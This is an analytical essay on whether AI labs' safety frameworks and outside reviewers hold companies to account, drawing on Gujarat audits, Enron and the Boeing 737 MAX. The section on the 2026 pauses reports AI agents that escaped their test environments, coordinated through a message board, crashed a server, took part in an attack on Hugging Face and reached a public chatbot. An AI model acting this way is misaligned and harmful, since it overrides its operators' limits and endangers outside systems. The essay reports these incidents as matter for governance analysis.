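The changes to the threshold for automated research matter more, since both duties to delay depend on it. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified this in April and revised it again in July. Under version 3.4, a model has not crossed the threshold if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing, even if AI tools make that pace dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement,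 and that a steady pace might simply continue. This may well be right, but the company redefined the threshold twice in a little over three months, soon after telling the public that it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed a related one.

### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, and its highest level is called Critical. It includes a clause, which Anthropic's original pledge lacked, that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

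OpenAI itself decides whether both conditions hold. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a company can usually argue that another one adds little risk and so meets the second condition. If two companies have such a clause, each can also cite the other's relaxed safeguards to justify relaxing its own.

The framework faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates who follow OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches the Critical level. The framework contains no safeguards for that level because OpenAI intended to update it before any model got there.

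OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. On 18 August it said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

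On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). This means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released it broadly as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

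The threshold worked as a warning: OpenAI announced its suspicion quickly, paused some training and testing, and added protections before release. But the framework was supposed to set out the necessary protections in advance, and it didn't. Not For Private Gain lists measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring, and argues that OpenAI improvised them. The campaign has long criticised OpenAI and is not neutral, but the dates support its claim. The protections may have been good, but outsiders had no earlier standard to measure them against.

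In September the campaign found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The text still described a corporate structure that OpenAI had replaced. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by early December.

OpenAI has since announced new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, whereas the Preparedness Framework makes that group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. The word "may" could just be loose drafting, but it would matter in a binding rule.

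### When a company's own promises become law

California's SB 53 is meant to supply the penalty that these promises lack. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. The law requires large AI developers to write and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise them for not following those frameworks. Developers may still change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days of an important change.

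The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. These duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company covered.

For a hypothetical model that would earn $2 billion in its first year, a two-week delay would postpone about $77 million of sales. The company would probably recover part of that later, but a single $1 million penalty would outweigh the gain from releasing early only if the company recovered nearly all of it. The penalty is therefore too small to make a promise binding, even if discovery and punishment are certain.

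Penalties for several violations could add up, and a court case would damage a company's reputation. The state can also seek other remedies, as in California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, which asks for an injunction as well as civil penalties. So far the law's main contribution may be to give a public official a reason to read these documents and a way to take a company to court. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics have already accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety laws when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

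SB 53 also gives companies an incentive to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as the framework the law requires. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond legal requirements. The commitments that appear only in the Preparedness Framework are therefore roughly those that OpenAI says it will keep but that California cannot penalise it for breaking.

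OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework differs greatly from its older Preparedness Framework. It lacks the older framework's promise to stop development at the Critical level. Under the older framework, OpenAI works with outside parties to test models and safeguards, while under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The older framework also covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. The newer one mostly covers models released to the public, even though the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face were unreleased.

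Anthropic has made a similar split, keeping a separate compliance framework for its legal duties while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. One innocent reason is that legal definitions of catastrophe are narrow (OpenAI's version includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident), and a company may want broader ones in its own policy. OpenAI may also follow the Preparedness Framework as faithfully as before.

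Still, a company's lawyers have good reason to keep firm promises out of the legal document, because the state can sue over a specific promise but not a vague one. The $1 million penalty is probably too small to stop a company from breaking a valuable promise, but it may be enough to stop the company from making one, since the company loses almost nothing by leaving it out. A company that made many promises and kept most of them could then face a penalty that a company that promised and did less would avoid.

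SB 53 limits this problem a little by forbidding materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could violate this rule. It would be better for the law to set the minimum that companies must promise, such as outside testing before release. The question may soon matter beyond California because OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would codify SB 53 and similar state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

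### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's boldest promise predates all these frameworks. In its 2018 Charter, the company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

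OpenAI decides whether a rival is close to building AGI, whether it is safety-conscious and whether it shares OpenAI's values. The rival must also be ahead, so a company that believes it will build AGI first will never think that the promise applies. Not For Private Gain reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that OpenAI will have built something he considers AGI, at least for internal use, before 2027.

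The clause has some outside support, because California and Delaware required OpenAI's for-profit company to adopt and publish the Charter when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that the clause was still on OpenAI's website but that there was little public indication of how OpenAI regards it. It asked the company to explain what it had done to prepare.

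InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI now defends commercial competition, arguing that it gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power. OpenAI could believe this and still intend to honor its Charter's promise to stop competing, but the argument is awkward for a company that made that promise.

The table applies the five parts of a binding promise to each of these commitments.

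| Promise | Trigger | Action | Judge | Penalty | Route to amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023 to February 2026) | Capability thresholds, often ambiguous | Clear | Anthropic | Reputation | Board approval, which removed the pledge |
| Anthropic's duties to delay (version 3.4) | Needs strong evidence about rivals | Clear, but can end when a lead does | Anthropic | Reputation | Board approval after consulting the trust |
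| OpenAI's halt at the Critical level | Fairly clear for cyber | Clear, but with no written safeguards for resuming | OpenAI | Mainly reputation | OpenAI, which may also adjust to rivals |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Risk above an "acceptable" level | No deployment without further safeguards | OpenAI, then possibly a court | Up to $1 million per violation | OpenAI, with publication within 30 days |
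| OpenAI's Charter clause | Unclear | Vague | OpenAI | Mainly reputation | Two states require OpenAI to adopt and publish the Charter |

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed down in 2026 when they could have carried on, even though none of these promises, as written, binds a company tightly. OpenAI paused some training in August, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's slower pace to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

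In September OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

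These decisions are better evidence of good intentions than any policy document, because the companies lost money and time by making them. A company that cared only about its next launch would have looked for a reason to continue and found one in the loosely written frameworks.

The companies mostly used their own judgement when they paused or delayed work. The August pause comes closest to following a prior rule. The Preparedness Framework called for a halt at the Critical level, and OpenAI paused some work when it could no longer rule that level out. But it had never written down the safeguards for that level, so it had no published test for when to resume. The September pause began with incidents, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it introduced new review processes. Anthropic presented its delay as its own choice, and under version 3.4 it can make that choice at any time.

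Judgement can respond to risks that listed thresholds miss. Nobody writing a framework in April 2025 was likely to foresee that agents in separate test environments would set up a message board and pass each other files. A company that waited for a listed threshold to be crossed might have done nothing.

However, OpenAI's judgement was worse before the public was watching. According to Not For Private Gain, staff connected suspicious activity by agents to a cyber test on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber testing three days later, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. It announced its pause only after the attack had become public. This is a reason not to assume that OpenAI would have paused unobserved, although publicity may not have made the difference, because a successful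 attack on another company is also much stronger evidence of danger than a crashed server.

OpenAI complains that it has to make these decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared capability limits. Each company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. This would answer much of Anthropic's objection to unilateral promises, because a company that paused would know that its rivals faced the same rule.

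The proposal still leaves open who would enforce the limits, and the trigger for them is also a problem. OpenAI suggests basing it on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

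## What makes a reviewer independent

A company can easily find an outside reviewer. Accountants, rating agencies, testing laboratories and consultants sell opinions, often to the company they are assessing. Whether such a reviewer is independent depends on at least seven things.

| Question | Answer that weakens the review |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer and can replace it? | The company, which can shop for a lenient one |
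| Who pays? | The company, on terms that depend on the verdict |
| What may the reviewer see? | Only what the company selects |
| Who sets the scope? | The company, which can leave out the main danger |
| Who may publish the findings? | Only the company |
| When does the review happen? | After the harm |
| Does the verdict advise or bind? | It advises, and nobody has to respond |

A reviewer can be independent in most respects and still be useless if it can't see the work it is meant to review. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit, inspects the firms that audit companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Audit firms can't choose or dismiss their inspectors. But some foreign governments forbid the board to inspect auditors in their countries, as *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality* notes. In those countries the board is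 fully independent, but its inspectors can't tell a good audit from a bad one.

A company that controls which reports are published can undermine independent review even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe project, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the company hires all five and publishes only the most favourable report, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one pass.

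A review can also fail because of its scope or timing. An engineer with complete access to a dam may truthfully report that the concrete is sound when the danger lies in the ground beneath it, which nobody asked her to inspect. A coroner is independent, can demand evidence and gives a public verdict, but investigates only after someone has died. Reviews after the event can still make people more careful next time, but that helps much less in a project whose first failure may be a catastrophe than in a hospital with many patients.

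A weak answer isn't always fatal, though. The data monitoring committees in clinical trials carry weight even though they usually only advise.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay reviewers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm to check independently whether the plant was within the limits. The firm's staff had to visit in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

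The court tried to limit conflicts of interest by barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Still, hardly anyone trusted the system. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and only skimmed them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up, but the court refused.

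Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a treatment with four parts:

- A random draw assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
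- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these "back-checks" took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

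The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent teams from the same colleges to a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare an auditor's report with what a second team found at the same outlet soon afterwards.

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where plants had hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster just below the limit.

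The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wants to please a client has no reason to hide good results, so this looks like the work of people who didn't measure at all and just wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

The same pattern held across the other pollutants. The table combines the paper's estimates for all of them, on the assumption that auditors never reported a legal reading as a violation.

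| Per 100 readings | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5 | 33.1 |
| Violations reported as legal | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Chance that a reading reported as legal is a violation | 34% | 8% |

The treatment therefore cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%. Auditors hired by the plants missed about two-thirds of violations, closer to the 80% missed by the invented self-certifier in the first section than to the 20% missed by the outside reviewer. These auditors were qualified outsiders with access to the site, but their verdicts were not much better than a plant's own might have been.

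Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported more violations at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. Higher pay alone can't explain the difference either, because a firm with more money to spend could have improved all its audits.

### From honest reports to cleaner plants

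Duflo and colleagues surveyed the plants again about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the untreated group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the fall was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

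The worst polluters cleaned up, but plants slightly over the limit mostly carried on as before, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. When its own inspectors found pollution below one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

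The experiment can't show which part of the treatment mattered most, because every treated plant received all the parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay, since reported pollution at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the whole treated group switched at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed.

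This matters for governments that copy only part of the package. Since 2015, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. Auditors there no longer have to please a plant to be hired again. But J-PAL's description of the scheme mentions neither back-checks nor accuracy bonuses, and if Gujarat left them out, auditors have less to lose by inventing numbers than they would under the full package.

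India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted random assignment in its national rules for environmental auditors. The rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or companies in which they have a financial interest. Government-assigned auditors may enter sites, take samples and demand documents. The rules also refer to audits that companies arrange themselves, but do not extend this right of access to those audits or specify how they fit with random assignment. Future guidelines will set the fees.

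The rules are weaker on publication and authority. Auditors must keep project information confidential, and Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* notes that nobody has to publish the reports. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. This is sensible when the auditor is corrupt, but it gives a polluter with friends in government a way around an honest auditor. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the official side must give written reasons, but this helps only if outsiders can read them.

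### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. When US house prices fell, the agencies had to downgrade thousands of securities, including many they had given their highest rating.

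These failures don't prove that the fees caused the bias, because many people who earned nothing from ratings also misjudged the housing market. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide stronger evidence. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that both judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. The gap between the two also predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade.

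Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by debt issuers and the other by investors. The difference between the ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake, as one would expect if the fees influenced the ratings. A constant difference could have meant only that the agencies used different methods.

Charging investors wouldn't remove every conflict. A pension fund that may hold only highly rated bonds might also welcome a generous rating, because it would have more bonds to choose from. In 2008, New York's Attorney General agreed a more modest reform with the agencies, under which issuers had to pay for ratings upfront. An agency could then give an unwelcome opinion without losing that fee, but issuers still decided which agency to hire next time.

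### Company audits after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services. Andersen had ample access and expertise, but it also had a great deal to lose by upsetting Enron. Its staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

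Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former SEC chairmen argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the company's board, so companies still choose and pay their auditors. The reform is therefore a test of whether inspection helps when the basic conflict of interest remains.

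Some countries shut out American inspectors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality* finds that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect did better audits than those it couldn't. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because governments that refuse inspections may differ in other ways that affect audits. Researchers also can't observe audit quality directly, so they rely on signs such as how often auditors warn that a company may fail.

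Studies of audits after inspections help with the first problem. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the US but used PCAOB-registered auditors. Audits improved after an auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, also reports that companies not subject to American rules produced better accounts after the PCAOB inspected their auditors.

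In Gujarat, by contrast, audit firms reported more honestly at plants with back-checks but still filed false reports elsewhere. The difference may arise because inspectors of company audits found poor methods, which a firm would then correct for all its clients. Gujarat's auditors presumably knew how to take a reading but chose not to when nobody was checking.

### Who reviews the reviewers?

If auditors need checking because they have their own interests, so do the engineers who check them and whoever checks the engineers. The chain seems to have no end, so a sceptic may conclude that society has to trust somebody eventually and might as well trust the company.

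Each further check can be much smaller than the last. If an auditor faces a 20% chance of a back-check, a bribe isn't worth taking when the work the auditor would lose if caught is worth more than five times the bribe. A third team that repeated one in 20 of the back-checks would need to visit only 1% of the original readings. But the back-checkers would then face only a 5% chance of being caught, so their penalty would have to be more than 20 times the bribe.

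A checker whose interests differ from the auditor's also doesn't need to be more honest than the auditor. The colleges in Gujarat were certified to audit a different class of plant, and would never work for the plants they back-checked. A plant that wanted a false report would have had to corrupt the auditor and then a college it had no business with, without knowing whether the college would visit.

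These protections can weaken. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a period longer than the study's two years. In 2019 the SEC fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly for using stolen information about which of its audits the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees, some of whom had moved to KPMG, were involved in the leak. The leak mattered because inspecting a small sample deters cheating only if the firm doesn't know which files the inspectors will open.

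A reviewer or regulator can also be captured, coming to serve the interests of those it should be checking. Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit* reports that the body chosen to certify and monitor India's environmental auditors comes under the Ministry of Commerce and Industry. It may do the job well, but there is a risk of capture when a body that polices polluters' auditors answers to a ministry responsible for industry.

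Publishing the evidence is probably the best way to end the chain of reviewers checking reviewers. Outsiders with different interests, such as neighbours, journalists and competitors, can then look for mistakes, so nobody has to appoint a final reviewer whom everyone trusts. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research organisation, told Down To Earth that the findings of environmental audits are rarely public, so valuable information often goes unused. But publication isn't enough if hardly anyone checks the evidence, as happened with the public registers of clinical trials. Some information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and then a second reviewer with different interests matters more.

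### Expertise and distance

The people who know a project best usually work on it, or did until recently. An outsider may miss a danger that any engineer on the team would notice, or stop a safe project because it looks strange. If the outsider relies on the company for explanations, much of the review may end up repeating what the company said.

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly once their incentives changed, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. But pollution is easy to audit, because engineers follow a standard procedure and the law sets a limit. Auditing a large company's accounts is harder, because an auditor may need a long time to learn how the business works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

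Longer assignments create a different risk. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial, even if they try. The experiment only partly addresses this, because auditors who visit a dye works three times a year don't get to know its managers the way Andersen's staff knew Enron's. A fixed term that the client can't shorten or extend is a reasonable compromise, because it gives the reviewer time to learn and no reason to please the client in the hope of being kept on.

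A reviewer's independence depends more on distance from the money than on distance from the subject. The two teams that Griffin and Tang studied worked for the same agency and rated the same kind of security, so both had expertise, but the more accurate team was further from the business of winning new deals. A reviewer can hire retired specialists or question a company's engineers, as long as the company doesn't choose which engineers the reviewer may speak to and someone without a stake reaches the verdict.

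Independence is harder to secure when nearly all the experts work, or hope to work, for the companies under review. This is a particular problem in frontier AI, but regulators of older technologies have faced it too. The US aviation regulator dealt with its shortage of engineers partly by authorising Boeing employees to certify Boeing's aircraft on its behalf.

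## Self-certification in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design, but most of the people who understand the design work for the manufacturer. Federal law therefore lets the agency delegate tests, inspections and even the issuing of certificates to qualified private people, and take the power back at any time. Approval of a Boeing aircraft goes roughly like this:

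1. Boeing applies for a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the regulations. For a new version of an old aircraft it applies for an amended certificate, and the FAA concentrates on what has changed.
2. Boeing and the FAA agree on plans that list the relevant rules and how Boeing will show that it meets them. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
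4. For delegated plans, other Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether the results meet the rules.
5. The FAA reviews the plans it kept and issues the type certificate.
6. Each aircraft that leaves the factory needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA or Boeing's representatives can issue it.

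For decades the FAA appointed such representatives one by one. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it authorise a whole company to select and manage the representatives. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". But Boeing employs and pays the unit's members, so they fail two of the basic tests of a reviewer's independence.

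### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines and their position on the wing changed how it handled in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

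The first version of MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees, and do so again if the pilot corrected it. Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after this change or analyse what would happen if parts of it failed, so its safety assessment no longer matched the aircraft.

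On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots fought the system until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off and killed 157 more, bringing the total to 346 deaths.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of what Boeing knew beforehand.

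| Date | What happened inside Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes four seconds. | No sign that anyone told it, although at least four authorized representatives knew |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed. | No sign that the representative told it |
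| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. | The officials who agreed to this did not know about the new version |
| June 2016 | A representative worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues dismissed the concerns. | The representative did not pass them on |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning light for disagreement between the sensors did not work on most of the fleet. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. | Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the first crash |

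The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote this account in a harsh tone, but most of the entries come from Boeing's own emails and test records. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

Deception was only part of the problem. The chief project engineer approved the stronger MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had called its failure catastrophic. Different people at Boeing knew each of these things. The person who signed for the company knew less than his staff, which weakens the usual argument for self-certification, that the company knows its product best.

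The representatives did not always break a rule by staying silent, either. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. By 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

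### Pressure on the certifiers

In a November 2016 Boeing survey of its authorized representatives, 39% of respondents had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Because the survey recorded perceptions, it cannot show how often pressure changed a decision. Senior managers kept the schedule in view with a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the programme called the clock an "excitement generator".

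Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so a representative who drew attention to MCAS risked triggering a requirement that would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. In a 2015 settlement of several enforcement cases, it required the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit to stop advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million, equal to about five hours of its 2018 gross profit. The survey that found undue pressure came almost a year after the settlement took effect.

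Handing every decision back to the FAA would not have been enough, because the regulator was under pressure too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787, and called this regulatory capture. In a 2020 survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the unrepaired design could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash followed within months.

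### Reform and the return of authority

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can act without a command from the pilot. It also gives the FAA a say in who joins a company's certification unit and bars managers from interfering with the unit's work. The provision that most directly addresses the failure over MCAS requires the FAA to check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical design features.

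Enforcing such rules is harder. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, during work to return the MAX to service, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit, leaving managers fewer ways to retaliate against the unit's members, but that managers could still do so through pay and furloughs. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the inspector general's office lists two as still open. One of those two is to update the rule on changed products, which governs how much of an old design a manufacturer can carry over without meeting current standards.

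The FAA took away only part of Boeing's certification authority. Boeing kept its ODA but could no longer issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft from 2019, or for 787s from 2022. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026 it returned the job to Boeing entirely, because findings over eight months were comparable whoever issued the certificates. It had also gradually raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47, according to Associated Press' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (2026).

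Alternating the weeks was a sensible experiment, because if Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, they should have found fewer faults than the FAA's. But everyone knew whose week it was and that the FAA would compare the results. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also reported more honestly when they expected a second team to check their readings. The comparison shows that Boeing's inspectors can match the FAA's while the FAA is watching closely, and the FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures* describes a later inspector-general audit that found weaknesses in that kind of production oversight.

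The experiment also provides no evidence about design. An aircraft with the faulty MCAS could have passed every final inspection, because it matched the FAA-approved design.

### The case for delegation

View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* argues that a regulator would need to build a second Boeing to repeat all of the company's work. The blog post says the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. It gives no source for these figures, but the inspector general also found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to balance certification with oversight. Delegation frees FAA engineers to examine the most important design decisions.

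An outside inspector can also miss things. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. According to the blog, the FAA itself was issuing airworthiness certificates when Boeing delivered that aircraft. The mistake was hidden by then, and an inspector would have needed to be in the factory earlier to see it.

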